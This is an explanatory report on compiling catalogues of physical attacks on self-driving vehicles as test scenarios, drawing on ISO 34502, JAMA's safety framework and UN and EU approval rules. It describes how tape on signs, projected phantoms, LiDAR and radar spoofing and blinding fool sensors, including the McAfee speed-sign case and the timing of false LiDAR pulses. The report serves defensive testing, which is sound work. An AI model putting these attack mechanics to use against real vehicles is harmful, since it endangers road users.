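# Catalogues of physical attacks as test scenarios for automated driving

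## What a catalogue of physical attacks is and the terms it uses

An attack catalogue is a maintained collection of physical attacks on self-driving vehicles, written as test scenarios so that a tester can run each attack against a vehicle and record whether the vehicle passes. A physical attack deliberately changes the vehicle's surroundings or sends a signal at its sensors, and needs no access to its computers. An attack catalogue combines scenario-based testing, in which engineers judge a vehicle by its behaviour in a defined set of traffic situations, with security research, in which people try to make a system fail.

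A case that became public in February 2020 illustrates what an entry has to contain. Researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a piece of black electrical tape, about two inches long, on a 35 mph speed-limit sign to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla classified the sign as 85 mph. The car's cruise control could take its set speed from the sign, and the car began to accelerate. The tester braked well before it reached 85 mph. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reported the result to general readers.

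An approval authority cannot test a requirement as vague as "the car should not be fooled by tape on a sign." The tester has to settle which sign to use, how long the tape is and where it goes, and how fast the car approaches, from what angle and in what light. The state of the controls also matters, because in McAfee's trials the car seemed to accelerate only when the driver engaged the cruise control by double-tapping its lever. The tester must also define what counts as being fooled, which could be a wrong number on the display, any acceleration at all, or a speed more than some margin above the true limit. Finally, the car must drive past the same sign without tape, because if it speeds past the clean sign, it has a fault unrelated to the attack.

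The tester records these decisions as a catalogue entry, which describes one attack with its parameters and their ranges, the traffic situation around it, and the criterion for passing. The traffic situation without the attack is the base scenario, which the tester also runs for comparison. The result holds only for the equipment tested. When McAfee tried a 2020 vehicle with a newer version of the camera, the vehicle did not appear susceptible, though the researchers called that check very limited.

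### The vehicle and its sensors

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task for sustained periods within stated conditions. These conditions (roads, speeds, weather and traffic) make up its operational design domain, or ODD. In the vocabulary standard ISO 34501, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), the term ADS covers only Levels 3 to 5 of the usual scale of driving automation. The 2016 Tesla is below Level 3 because its cruise control assisted a human driver who remained in charge. The tape case is therefore a good model for writing a test, but it is poor evidence of how an ADS would perform in that test.

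Five kinds of sensor matter for physical attacks. A camera records visible light, and the ADS depends on it for signs, lane markings and the colour of traffic lights. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar times the reflections of radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. Ultrasonic sensors emit sound too high for people to hear and measure distances of a few metres, mostly for parking and slow manoeuvres. A satellite positioning receiver (GPS is the best-known system) works out the vehicle's location from the timing of signals from several satellites.

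An ADS usually combines data from several sensors, a technique known as sensor fusion, and may add a detailed stored map. An attack that fools one sensor may therefore not be enough to fool the ADS. If the map gives a limit of 35 mph for the road, the ADS can use it to reject a camera reading of 85 mph. A test of the camera alone would not show whether the ADS does this or lets the camera's reading override the map.

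### Physical attacks and their four families

Researchers first studied attacks on image recognition by changing the pixels of digital pictures. *A comprehensive survey of physical adversarial vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why such attacks work poorly against a vehicle. The camera sees the altered object from changing distances and angles and in varying weather. An attacker can alter the object but not the background behind it. The alteration has to be strong enough for the camera to register, so it can be inconspicuous but not invisible. A printer reproduces only some colours, with errors. These constraints suggest that a catalogue entry has to fix or vary viewing distance, angle, weather, the area covered, contrast and print quality, though the survey does not present the constraints as test parameters.

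Four families of attack cover most of what a catalogue would hold. The names are working labels and the boundaries between them are loose.

- Sign tampering changes a real object that the vehicle relies on, with tape, stickers or paint; altered road markings belong here as well.
- Phantom projection throws an image onto a road, wall or other surface so that the camera registers something that has no solid body, such as a pedestrian or a sign.
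- Spoofing sends a sensor a false signal in the form it is built to receive, for instance laser pulses timed to resemble reflections from an obstacle, or imitation satellite signals that yield a wrong position.
- Blinding floods a sensor with light or other energy until it detects little or nothing.

The meaning of "spoofed" varies. In ISO 34502, the standard on scenario-based evaluation, it includes stickers on traffic signs. The narrower sense, which covers only transmitted signals, is more practical for a catalogue because testers need a transmitter for those attacks and tape for the stickers.

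Zhao and colleagues sort the literature differently, by the sensor attacked, the perception task disturbed, and whether the researchers tried the attack in the real world, in a simulator or only on digital images. By their count, attacks on traffic sign recognition and vehicle detection make up half of the published physical attacks they cover. A catalogue compiled straight from the literature would therefore start with many attacks involving signs and few involving traffic lights, which account for about a twentieth of the attacks covered.

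### Four levels of scenario detail

Engineers describe the same traffic situation at four levels of detail. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) traces this scheme to the PEGASUS research project. The definitions below follow *Scenario abstraction*, part of ASAM's documentation for the scenario language OpenSCENARIO. The example is a cut-in, in which a car from another lane moves in front of the automated vehicle. Its wording and numbers are invented.

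| Level | What it contains | The cut-in at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary words, which software cannot process | On a motorway, a car from the next lane pulls in close ahead of the automated vehicle |
| Abstract | A formal description with constraints, readable by people and software | Road with at least two lanes; the other car starts in an adjacent lane and ends in the same lane, ahead |
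| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Automated vehicle at 80–120 km/h; other car 0–20 km/h slower; gap of 10–40 m as it enters the lane |
| Concrete | Every value fixed for every moment | 100 km/h; 10 km/h slower; gap of 20 m; one stretch of road, one trajectory, dry, noon |

A scenario's legal space, as ASAM calls it, is the set of all courses of events that the scenario permits. Scenario A is a concretisation of scenario B, and B is an abstraction of A, when A's legal space is a subset of B's. Each value that the tester fixes shrinks the legal space. Testers can run only concrete scenarios, whether on a track or in a simulator, because a real or simulated car always drives on a particular road at a particular speed.

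To get from the logical to the concrete level, a tester picks values from the ranges at regular steps, at random or from a probability distribution. With steps of 10 km/h for both speeds and 10 m for the gap, the ranges in the table give 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 concrete scenarios. If an attacker shines a bright light at the camera during the cut-in, at three brightnesses and from three angles, there are 60 × 3 × 3 = 540 runs with the attack, plus the 60 base runs without it. Smaller steps would raise the number quickly. ASAM also points out that no finite set of logical scenarios covers every case of an abstract one.

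Ranges also allow combinations that are impossible or uninformative. A car travelling at 5 km/h covers just under three metres in two seconds, so a scenario cannot require it to cover ten metres in that time. Other combinations are possible but leave very little time to react. If a car enters 10 m ahead and is 20 km/h slower, contact occurs in 1.8 seconds unless one of the vehicles changes speed. An ADS might fail there even with no light shining at it, and only the base run would show this.

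### Threat lists and image benchmarks

A threat list records what an attacker could do, such as "manipulation of traffic signs", and may include a rating of how feasible each attack is. It contains no speeds, distances or pass marks, so two laboratories could test the same entry by taping different signs in different light and report opposite results. A test case needs more detail. *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, iTeh Standards' summary of the test-case standard ISO 34505, lists an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and the expected result. The compiler of a catalogue can still use a threat list to decide which attacks to write up.

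An attack benchmark of images is a fixed collection of altered pictures, with a score for how many of them a recognition program gets wrong. It is precise and repeatable, but it involves no moving vehicle. McAfee's researchers also began without a car. They designed stickers that led their own webcam-based program to classify a stop sign as an "Added Lane" sign, then concluded that cars of the time did not use stop signs to trigger braking or any other automated function, so the error would not have changed how any car behaved. Misread speed-limit signs did change how a car drove, but only through one cruise-control feature, which the team found by searching owners' forums and release notes.

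*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) uses an example without an attacker to show how a perception failure can lead to harm. Sudden glare may cause the camera software to miss the vehicle ahead in one frame. The tracking software, which follows objects from frame to frame, will very likely fill the gap. If it does not, the failure becomes a hazard for the whole vehicle, but it leads to harm only in a dangerous situation, such as a short following distance at speed. Such glare is a perception disturbance, a factor that prevents the sensors from correctly detecting or recognising the surroundings. Blinding causes a similar disturbance on purpose, and an attacker can choose the moment and keep it up for many frames. A catalogue entry has to cover the chain through to possible harm, whereas an image benchmark covers only the start, so the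 entry includes a traffic situation and a criterion for the vehicle's behaviour.

The vehicle may be simulated. Simulation makes hundreds of runs practical, but Zhao and colleagues note that an attack that works in a simulator may not work on the road.

### The standards involved

Five documents or families of documents come up throughout the subject, and none of them has physical attacks as its main business.

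- ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation.
- ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, including the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) by which engineers identify attacks and rate their feasibility and impact.
- UN Regulation 155 makes the management of cyber security a condition for the approval of a vehicle type.
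- ISO 34502, ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), gives guidance on evaluating the safety of an ADS through scenarios on limited-access highways.
- OpenSCENARIO, from the standards association ASAM, is a pair of languages for writing scenarios that software can process: an XML format for scenarios ready to run and a declarative language, OpenSCENARIO DSL, for abstract ones.

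### Whether an official catalogue exists

It is unclear whether any regulator, consumer test programme or standards body has adopted a public catalogue of physical attacks, but the industry is familiar with catalogues of ordinary traffic scenarios. ISO lists the scenario catalogues of NCAP, the consumer programmes that award cars safety ratings, among the inputs to an evaluation under ISO 34502. The evaluation itself produces a catalogue of critical scenarios.

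UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. They consist of a global technical regulation and a parallel UN Regulation, number 185, on the approval of vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for the technical regulation, under which manufacturers must run a safety management system, validate the ADS in virtual, track and road tests, document a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle drives safely) and monitor vehicles after release. The summary does not mention an attack catalogue, but it is only one paragraph about a long regulation, and the full text or its guidance could include one.

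UN Regulation 155 is perhaps a likelier place for an official catalogue, since it deals with security. Under guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs, approval authorities upload cyber security information to a shared platform at least 14 days before they grant a first approval, and again whenever they update their assessment methods or criteria. Other authorities can then comment. Attack tests could circulate this way among officials without becoming public, so even a thorough search of published documents might miss a catalogue in use. Such a search would need to cover the annexes of Regulation 155, the protocols of Euro NCAP, the test procedures of the US road safety agency NHTSA, and national standards. Without it, there is no good reason to claim either that an official catalogue exists or that none does.

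## How ISO 34502 handles physical attacks

An evaluation under ISO 34502 produces a catalogue of critical scenarios. The standard's guidance covers only limited-access highways and excludes cybersecurity, misuse and the human–machine interface. However, Clause 4 uses stickers on traffic signs as an example.

### The scope exclusion and the sticker example

ISO 34502 divides the work of finding an ADS's hazardous scenarios and evaluating their risk into numbered tasks. Task 1.1 starts from the traffic scenarios the vehicle may meet, and task 1.2 starts from the system and its weaknesses. Task 3 is the security work, for which the standard refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434. A safety issue can belong to several tasks, and the standard's example is an adversarial attack, or "physical hack", in which stickers on signs spoof the sensors. Engineers identify the relevant attack scenarios under task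 3 and evaluate under tasks 1.1 and 1.2 whether the system is sufficiently robust against them.

The exclusion and the example are compatible if the exclusion covers only the discovery and rating of attacks, not the later tests. That would be a sensible division of labour, since security engineers know what an attacker can do and safety engineers know how a misread sign affects a car approaching a queue. But under ISO's drafting rules an example cannot create a requirement, so a safety team could cite the scope to leave attacks out, and the manufacturer could still argue that it conforms to the standard without having tested any stickers.

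The standard's restriction to limited-access highways also excludes most attacks involving stop signs, traffic lights at crossings and phantom pedestrians on city streets. Attacks involving speed-limit signs, lane markings, false LiDAR obstacles and blinding lights remain in scope. For city traffic, someone compiling a catalogue could take base scenarios from the *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA). JAMA extended its traffic scenarios to ordinary roads in 2023 and added pedestrians in version 4.0 (March 2026).

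### The steps of Clause 4

After the introductory clause 4.1, the process runs through seven steps, each of which feeds the next.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 Safety test objectives | Risk acceptance principles, regulations, the ODD, the design of the ADS, existing scenario catalogues | Safety properties that the tests have to demonstrate |
| 4.3 Relevant scenario space | The objectives and the ODD | The scenarios that matter for this ADS |
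| 4.4 Critical scenarios | The scenario space and the risk factors in it | A catalogue of critical scenarios |
| 4.5 Test scenarios | The critical scenarios | A representative set that covers the space |
| 4.6 Concrete scenarios and allocation | The test scenarios and the available platforms | Scenarios with fixed values, each assigned to a platform |
| 4.7 Execution | The concrete scenarios | Test results |
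| 4.8 Evaluation | The results and the objectives | An overall result for the ADS |

An invented example shows how the steps would apply to an attack. Someone has taped a temporary 60 km/h sign at motorway roadworks so that the 6 looks like an 8, and a queue of cars is stopped a short distance beyond it.

The safety test objectives come from general principles of acceptable risk. One is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Another, "positive risk balance", is that automated driving should prevent more harm than it adds. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers break such principles down into measurable targets for each class of scenario. Attacks could form a class with its own target.

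That target should not be a rate per hour of driving, because with an attack the rate depends on how often somebody chooses to tape a sign. ISO gives such a rate as one possible objective, in which the perception software passes on wrongly perceived objects less than once in a set number of hours. Another example in the same clause suits attacks better, because it limits how often undesired behaviour occurs within a given scenario. The tape is then present in every run, and the tester counts failures. If the limit is 1%, 299 independent runs without a failure support it at 95% confidence, since 0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05. Repeating one identical run in a simulator would not count as 299 tests. JAMA cites estimates that about 11 billion miles of driving would be needed to demonstrate the safety of an ADS at the same confidence, and those miles might not include a taped sign.

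The relevant scenario space depends on the ODD, and the security engineers' attacks would add a further dimension alongside road type and weather. Declaring tampered signs outside the ODD would do little to help a manufacturer avoid the tests, because the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's framework requires an ADS to detect whether it is inside its ODD. The ADS would therefore have to tell tampered signs from sound ones, and if it could do that, the manufacturer would hardly need the exclusion.

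Engineers derive critical scenarios by looking for risk factors. ISO defines a risk factor as anything in a scenario that raises the probability of harm, its severity, or both, and a critical scenario as one with at least one risk factor. Neither definition depends on intent, so tape on a sign counts as a risk factor just as mud would. A hazardous scenario is one in which harm occurs unless someone or something other than the ADS prevents it. The roadworks scenario is critical once the tape is on the sign, but it is hazardous only if the ADS would hit the queue without outside intervention.

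ISO's annexes group critical scenarios under traffic, perception and vehicle control. JAMA derives nearly the same division from the stages of driving, which are perceiving, deciding and operating the car. It then sorts perception disturbances by what happens to the sensor signal. Its introductory examples are all accidental, such as a bicycle rack that covers a sensor or a heavy load that tilts the car and its sensors. A blinding lamp fits easily among them, because an overexposed camera image is equally useless whether the light comes from the sun or from an attacker. The taped sign fits less well, because the camera may record the sign and the tape perfectly, and the error arises only when software interprets the image.

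The engineers choose a representative set of the critical scenarios to test. ISO suggests varying the properties of known hazardous scenarios to discover unknown ones, and an annex covers random search within constraints. A tester who had found one piece of tape that works as an attack would vary its length and position, the approach speed and the distance to the queue. This can reveal worse versions of the same attack, but it is unlikely to lead testers to a different kind of attack, such as one that uses lasers.

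The tester then fixes the values and assigns each scenario to a simulator, a closed track or a public road. Taping a sign on an open motorway would endanger people outside the test, so the tester has to use the simulator or the track for this attack. ISO also allows tests of single components, so a tester could first show the camera many patterns of tape and take only those that fool it to the track. The worst-case values of a risk factor depend on the system, for instance on the number and positions of its sensors. Two manufacturers could therefore share the logical scenario but would need different concrete ones, because a camera behind a lorry's windscreen sees the tape from a different angle than a camera in a low car.

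During execution, testers need evidence that the attack took place. If the tape came loose or the laser missed the sensor, a pass would not show that the system can handle the attack. In the final evaluation, the team combines the results into an overall judgement and may send the design back for changes. Attacks are rare in traffic, so they would barely affect the total if the team weighted each result by how often its scenario occurs. It therefore makes sense to report them separately.

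### Attacks on a learned classifier

Even if a manufacturer accepts that attacks belong in the process, the scenario-based analysis can miss many attacks on signs. ISO has engineers consider only the general physical limits of a system, such as a sensor's field of view, and disregard the weaknesses of a particular implementation. One of ISO's examples of such a weakness is a machine-learning algorithm that cannot classify a detected object correctly. Many sign attacks exploit this weakness, for instance by making a small change to a 6 so that the software reads it as an 8.

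ISO has a good reason for the restriction. When an analysis hardly depends on the implementation, several vehicles can share the same scenario space, and a regulator can use the analysis without knowing how each product works inside. This is an advantage for blinding, because any camera's image saturates above some brightness. It is much less useful for tape. McAfee's tape fooled one version of a camera system but apparently not a newer one, and nobody could have predicted the difference from the road or the sign.

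ISO assigns implementation-specific weaknesses to the system-based analysis of task 1.2, for which it refers to ISO 21448 and to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for malfunctions. Abbaspour and colleagues, of the chipmaker Qualcomm, give an example of such an analysis for a driver-assistance function, below the level of an ADS, that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The perception software may wrongly classify a road as suitable, and the function may then switch on where the driver still needs to steer.

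A conventional analysis of malfunctions placed this function in the lowest category, with no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible for the car. The SOTIF analysis still identified a hazard that could cause severe injuries. The team traced it through a tree of causes to a possible flaw in what the software had learned. For the example, they assumed that the remaining risk was too high and added a requirement for diverse sensing to keep the function within its ODD. Engineers could apply the same method to the roadworks, working back from "the ADS adopts a speed limit that is too high" to "the classifier reads a taped 6 as an 8".

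ISO notes that knowledge from one analysis can support the other, and that the system-based analysis can produce scenarios to run. The standard does not settle how exactly a catalogue entry should specify an attack. An entry that prescribes one exact pattern of tape is easy to run and repeat, but it tests only whether an ADS resists that pattern, and a manufacturer could train its classifier on the published picture. An entry could instead limit the area and colour of the tape and require the tester to search for the worst pattern for each ADS. That would test robustness better, but it would need many more runs, and the results would be harder to compare between vehicles.

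### Whether a published attack is foreseeable

The UN forum for vehicle regulations set out the usual limit on what a manufacturer must prepare for in a 2019 framework document. It requires that an automated vehicle, within its operational domain, not cause injury or death in accidents that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) treats foreseeability and preventability as independent, which gives four quadrants. The attacks in the last column are illustrations added for this report and do not come from JAMA.

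| Quadrant | JAMA's approach | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| A: foreseeable, preventable | The ADS has to avoid the accident; if it does not, it is not safe enough | Tape on a speed-limit sign |
| B: foreseeable, unpreventable | The ADS reduces the harm | A very bright light at the moment another car cuts in closely |
| C: unforeseeable, preventable | Developers collect such events and use them to improve the ADS | A new trick against one sensor that the other sensors could have exposed |
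| D: unforeseeable, unpreventable | Society deals with the consequences, for example through insurance | A new trick that deceives every sensor and leaves no time to react |

JAMA evaluates only quadrant A and leaves the other three to best efforts. This framework does not require testing for attacks that count as unforeseeable.

Publishing an attack arguably makes it foreseeable. JAMA defines foreseeable events as those that people can normally anticipate from past cases, the circumstances or expert knowledge. A published attack is both a past case and a source of expert knowledge. The attack using tape on a speed-limit sign was published in 2020, and two years later ISO used stickers on signs as its example of a physical attack. A manufacturer could hardly claim today that nobody had thought of such an attack. Manufacturers can also take precautions, such as checking the camera's reading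 against a stored map.

The argument against including published attacks rests on the words "normally" and "reasonably". JAMA sets its quantitative ranges partly from observed traffic and accident records, where rare sabotage would barely appear. A paper may demonstrate an attack on one sensor, with expensive equipment, in conditions the researchers chose. This proves that the attack is possible but is weak evidence that a motorist will ever encounter it. If publication were enough, manufacturers would have a new duty after every laboratory result, and the list of attacks would grow faster than anyone could test them.

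This objection is convincing for elaborate laboratory attacks but weak for cheap ones that other people can repeat. The past frequency of an attack in traffic is a poor guide to its future frequency, because anyone who reads about the attack can try it the next day. A better measure is feasibility, which engineers already rate in a TARA by the cost, skill, equipment and access an attacker needs. By that measure, tape on a sign is foreseeable now, while a laser that has to follow a moving car from a distance might become foreseeable only when someone makes the equipment simple to use. Engineers also need to foresee only the kind of attack, not each strip of tape. Logical scenarios already use ranges because nobody can predict each cut-in.

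JAMA counts an accident as preventable if a competent and careful human driver would have avoided it. Such a driver would probably read the 60 through the tape, or at least brake for the queue, so that accident is preventable. Bright light dazzles people too, and at a short distance even a careful driver might crash. The comparison is odd when an attacker sends false signals to a LiDAR, because people have no LiDAR and the human driver would see an empty road and drive on. Taken literally, the test makes every such accident preventable, which sets a strict standard for the ADS.

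JAMA also limits its evaluation to situations where the danger has already materialised or the vehicle is carrying out ordinary functions. It leaves situations that might become dangerous, such as a lorry ahead with a load that looks likely to fall, to competition between manufacturers. A taped sign on an empty motorway comes close to that category because the car drives too fast but has nothing to hit. A tester could still include it as a check of compliance with traffic rules, which JAMA counts among the ordinary functions. The roadworks example clearly falls within JAMA's limits because the queue gives the car something to hit.

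### The position in current standards

The first edition of ISO 34502, from November 2022, is still current, so its scope exclusion still applies. ISO listed no revision in June 2026, and the British standards body BSI still listed the standard (*Road vehicles*, 2022) as current that August.

ISO 34505, published in June 2025, explains how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases for ADSs of Level 3 and above. ISO lists functional safety and SOTIF as its focus and does not list security, but says the content generally also applies to test scenarios unrelated to safety. The format would suit an attack entry well. One clause covers comparing the specified test case with the executed one, and a tester could record there that the laser had reached its target.

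ISO's criteria for evaluating scenarios, which include frequency, criticality and complexity, are less favourable to testing attacks. A road sign altered with tape ahead of a traffic queue is highly critical, but its frequency is unknown and presumably very low. A team that gave frequency the most weight would test this scenario last or drop it.

ISO/TS 5083 addresses security a little more directly. ISO 34502 refers readers to the technical report ISO/TR 4804 for guidance on SOTIF, functional safety and security together. In April 2025, ISO replaced that report with ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025). ISO lists "connections to cybersecurity concerns" among the main changes, and one subclause covers cybersecurity monitoring once vehicles are in operation. ISO moved the document to the "to be revised" stage in December 2025, and the new project's scope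 "outlines cybersecurity considerations" alongside design, verification and validation. An outline could direct engineers to attack tests, but it is unlikely to contain test scenarios with parameter ranges.

### The position in UN and EU rules

The UN forum adopted its rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026 in two votes, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported. In one, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part and approved the rules unanimously. Parties to this agreement accept one another's vehicles without further checks. In the other, thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, expected the rules to enter into force in January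 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a period of roughly one month. Guichard's date is probably safer because it comes from a named official.

According to WAM, manufacturers must show that their ADS poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Neither news report mentions deliberate attacks, but reports this short could easily omit them. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary, describes the required level of safety as preventing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries. If that paraphrase is accurate, an approval authority could demand tests of well-known attacks even if no clause names them, and the dispute over what counts as foreseeable would have legal consequences.

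The UN rules do include some security requirements. In April 2026 the UN's working group on cyber security had a review of the "cyber and software requirements in the ADS Regulation" on its agenda, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Those requirements may do no more than refer to Regulation 155. Officials are also preparing an interpretation document. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes it as guidance on the requirements and the evidence for them, with a refined version due at the session of 14–18 September 2026. Authorities that wanted attack scenarios could recommend them in that document without amending the regulation. National law could also include them. China's representative told the working party that her country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

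In the recitals of the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, the European Commission calls for manufacturers to document that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks "in the relevant scenarios" throughout its lifetime. The recital does not specify whether a scenario with an attacker is relevant. Unless the detailed annexes do, a manufacturer and an authority could disagree in good faith.

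Regulation 155 deals with attackers directly, but its definition of cyber security fits some physical attacks better than others. The version on EUR-Lex defines it as a condition in which vehicles and their functions "are protected from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Imitation satellite signals fit this reasonably well because they enter the vehicle through an electronic receiver. Tape on a sign is harder to classify because it affects a function of the vehicle but touches no component, and the camera works as intended. An authority that wanted to require tests with tape would have a simpler argument under the ADS rules, which require the manufacturer to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, whatever caused it to misread the sign.

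## Sorting attacks by their effect on the sensor signal

Someone compiling a catalogue can sort attacks into effect classes, each containing attacks that change the sensor signal or the perceived scene in the same way, whatever device the attacker uses. A blinding lamp and tape on a sign belong in different classes because their effects differ. JAMA's scheme for accidental disturbances is a good starting point, because several kinds of attack fit into it.

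### From the driving task to the physics of the sensors

Natural phenomena and traffic can combine in practically endless ways, so JAMA divides driving into three processes and lists what can disturb each one, rather than listing every driving environment. Perception supplies the positions of surrounding traffic, the vehicle's own position and traffic information such as signs. Decision turns these into a path and a target speed, and operation turns those into commands for the vehicle's actuators.

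JAMA uses rain to show why sorting by effect helps. The word "rain" is enough for a person, but it covers two separate problems for an ADS. Raindrops weaken sensor signals, which disturbs perception, and a wet road reduces tyre grip, which disturbs operation. "Laser attack" is just as vague, since a laser might add false echoes to a LiDAR or wash out a camera image, and each effect needs its own test.

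JAMA first sorts the causes of perception disturbances by whether they arise in the vehicle and its sensors, in the surroundings, or in the object that the sensor should recognise. It then identifies which physical process each cause disturbs. Cameras depend on visible light, LiDAR on infrared light and radar on radio waves, so each has its own list of disturbance principles. JAMA covers satellite positioning separately, under connectivity, and notes that satellite errors can lead to lost, degraded or misinterpreted signals. It has no list of disturbance principles for ultrasonic sensors, so a catalogue that covers parking would have to add one.

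### Wanted signal, noise and unwanted signal

JAMA calls the signal from the object to be perceived the target signal (S). Noise (N) and undesired signals (U) interfere with it. In a LiDAR, noise may be steady or pulsed, and undesired signals include reflections from other objects. The ratios S/N and D/U describe how well the target signal stands out from the noise and from the undesired signals, respectively. D stands for "desired" and means the same signal as S.

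The signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) alone does not identify an attack. Suppose a LiDAR receives an echo of strength 10 against noise of strength 2, so that S/N is 5. An attacker could reduce the ratio to 0.5 either by shining infrared light at the sensor, which raises the noise to 20, or by covering the object with dark material, which weakens the echo to 1. The LiDAR may miss the object in both cases, but a filter against stray light would help only in the first. JAMA lists weakening of the target signal and added noise in separate columns, and effect classes should also separate them.

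D/U also depends on distance. A radar wave travels to the object and back, and the echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power of the distance. A false signal sent by an attacker travels one way and weakens with the square. If the attacker stands next to the object, doubling the distance makes the echo 16 times weaker but the false signal 4 times weaker, so D/U falls to a quarter. An entry for such an attack therefore must include the distance as well as the transmitter's power.

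For radar, JAMA distinguishes a low D/U, which can make the radar lose a real car among other signals, from an increase in U, which can make it report a car that does not exist. A radar on another vehicle can cause both problems, and so could an attacker's transmitter.

JAMA counts three kinds of error in its camera matrices:

- A false negative is a failure to detect something that is present.
- A false positive is the detection of something that does not exist.
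- A position or velocity error puts a real object in the wrong place or gives it the wrong speed.

The LiDAR matrix uses "undetected" and "misdetected" for the first two. None of these counts records a delay. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) lists delays in detection and classification, as well as errors, as possible results of both natural and adversarial interference. A vehicle at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in one second, so an attack that only delays detection by a second can still cause a crash. A catalogue should record the time of detection as well as whether it happened.

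Attackers can also exploit the signal's arrival time, which matters little in accidental disturbances. JAMA notes that an object's speed affects when its LiDAR echo arrives but does not treat this as a disturbance. An attacker who sends false pulses mainly controls the distance of false points through their arrival time, because the LiDAR calculates distance from it. A pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds earlier than the real echo produces a point 15 metres closer.

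### How to read the camera matrix

JAMA combines causes and principles in a matrix for each sensor. Each row is a cause, and each column is a principle, meaning a way the signal or its processing can go wrong. The camera's columns are in processing order, from the lens through the image sensor and image processing to feature extraction, classification, position estimation and tracking. Symbols mark the effect as small, medium or large, and the end of each row shows which kinds of error can result.

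One row covers light from behind the object, such as the late-afternoon sun or an oncoming car's headlights. JAMA rates the effect as medium and classes it as a false negative, because the camera may miss an object in front of the light.

Another row covers invisible light from a point source, with the sun and an infrared projector as examples. The effect is again medium, but JAMA marks a false positive and a position or velocity error instead of a false negative. Cameras can register light that people can't see, so the image may contain a bright spot that no driver would notice. JAMA built the matrix for accidental causes, but this row already includes a device that an attacker could use. A projector strong enough to blind the camera would also cause false negatives, so the row would need another mark.

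The third example is a roadside object whose shape the software mistakes for a person or an obstruction. JAMA also rates this as medium and associates it with a false positive and a position or velocity error. The light is ordinary and the image can be clear.

The columns help reduce the number of tests. JAMA treats causes in the same column as interchangeable because they share a physical mechanism. The tester picks one whose parameter range is at least as severe as anything expected in the ODD, and also considers how easy it is to reproduce. For example, if a lamp can produce the same backlight as the sun at every relevant brightness and angle, the tester can use the lamp instead of waiting for a clear evening.

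A test with low sun may not cover a blinding attack, because the ranges may differ. JAMA takes its ranges from legal limits, such as the closure of roads when visibility falls below 50 metres, and from environmental statistics, such as the height of the sun. Neither source limits an attacker's lamp, which may be brighter than the sun's reflection on a wet road, follow the car or flash on and off. Such an attack often belongs in an existing column but needs a wider range, which has to be based on what the attacker's equipment can do.

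JAMA also combines disturbances only where one makes the other worse. A projected image would be stronger in darkness than in bright sunshine, so a catalogue should test projections at night and could leave out most combinations with sun.

### Five attacks placed in the matrices

The following mapping is illustrative and does not come from JAMA.

| Attack | Nearest accidental cause | Fit |
|---|---|---|
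| Blinding a camera | Low sun, headlights, reflections inside the lens | Good, with a wider range of brightness |
| Injecting LiDAR points | Direct light from another vehicle | Partial: accidental light is not timed to form an object |
| Removing LiDAR points | Dark material, or direct light from another vehicle | Good for material, partial for a laser |
| Projecting a pedestrian | Background shape mistaken for a person | Partial: the row assumes a real object |
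| Altering the number on a sign | Dirt on the sign or an object covering it | Poor: the row counts only missed signs |

Blinding fits best because the accidental cause and the attack affect the image in the same way. A very bright light can also reflect between lens parts and leave bright patches in the image. JAMA rates this effect as large and counts it as a false negative. An attacker might try to make the patches resemble an object. The attack would then cause a false positive and belong to a different effect class from ordinary blinding.

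JAMA's matrix covers the source of injected LiDAR points but not their pattern. It rates direct light from another vehicle as having a large effect and lists both undetected and misdetected objects. Stray pulses from another car's LiDAR would probably produce scattered points, which software can discard as noise, whereas an attacker would time the pulses so that the points together resemble the back of a car. The entry for this attack therefore needs parameters for the number and arrangement of the points, which a test of accidental interference could leave out.

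Attacks can belong to different classes even if they all remove points from the LiDAR data. Dark material weakens the real echo, as the colour and material of an ordinary car can. A laser can remove points without touching the object. For instance, if a LiDAR keeps only the strongest return in each direction, a stronger false pulse replaces the real echo. The object disappears from its true position in both cases, but the first attack reduces S and the second adds U. Increasing the laser power of the vehicle's own LiDAR might help against either attack, whereas checking pulse timing would help only against the second.

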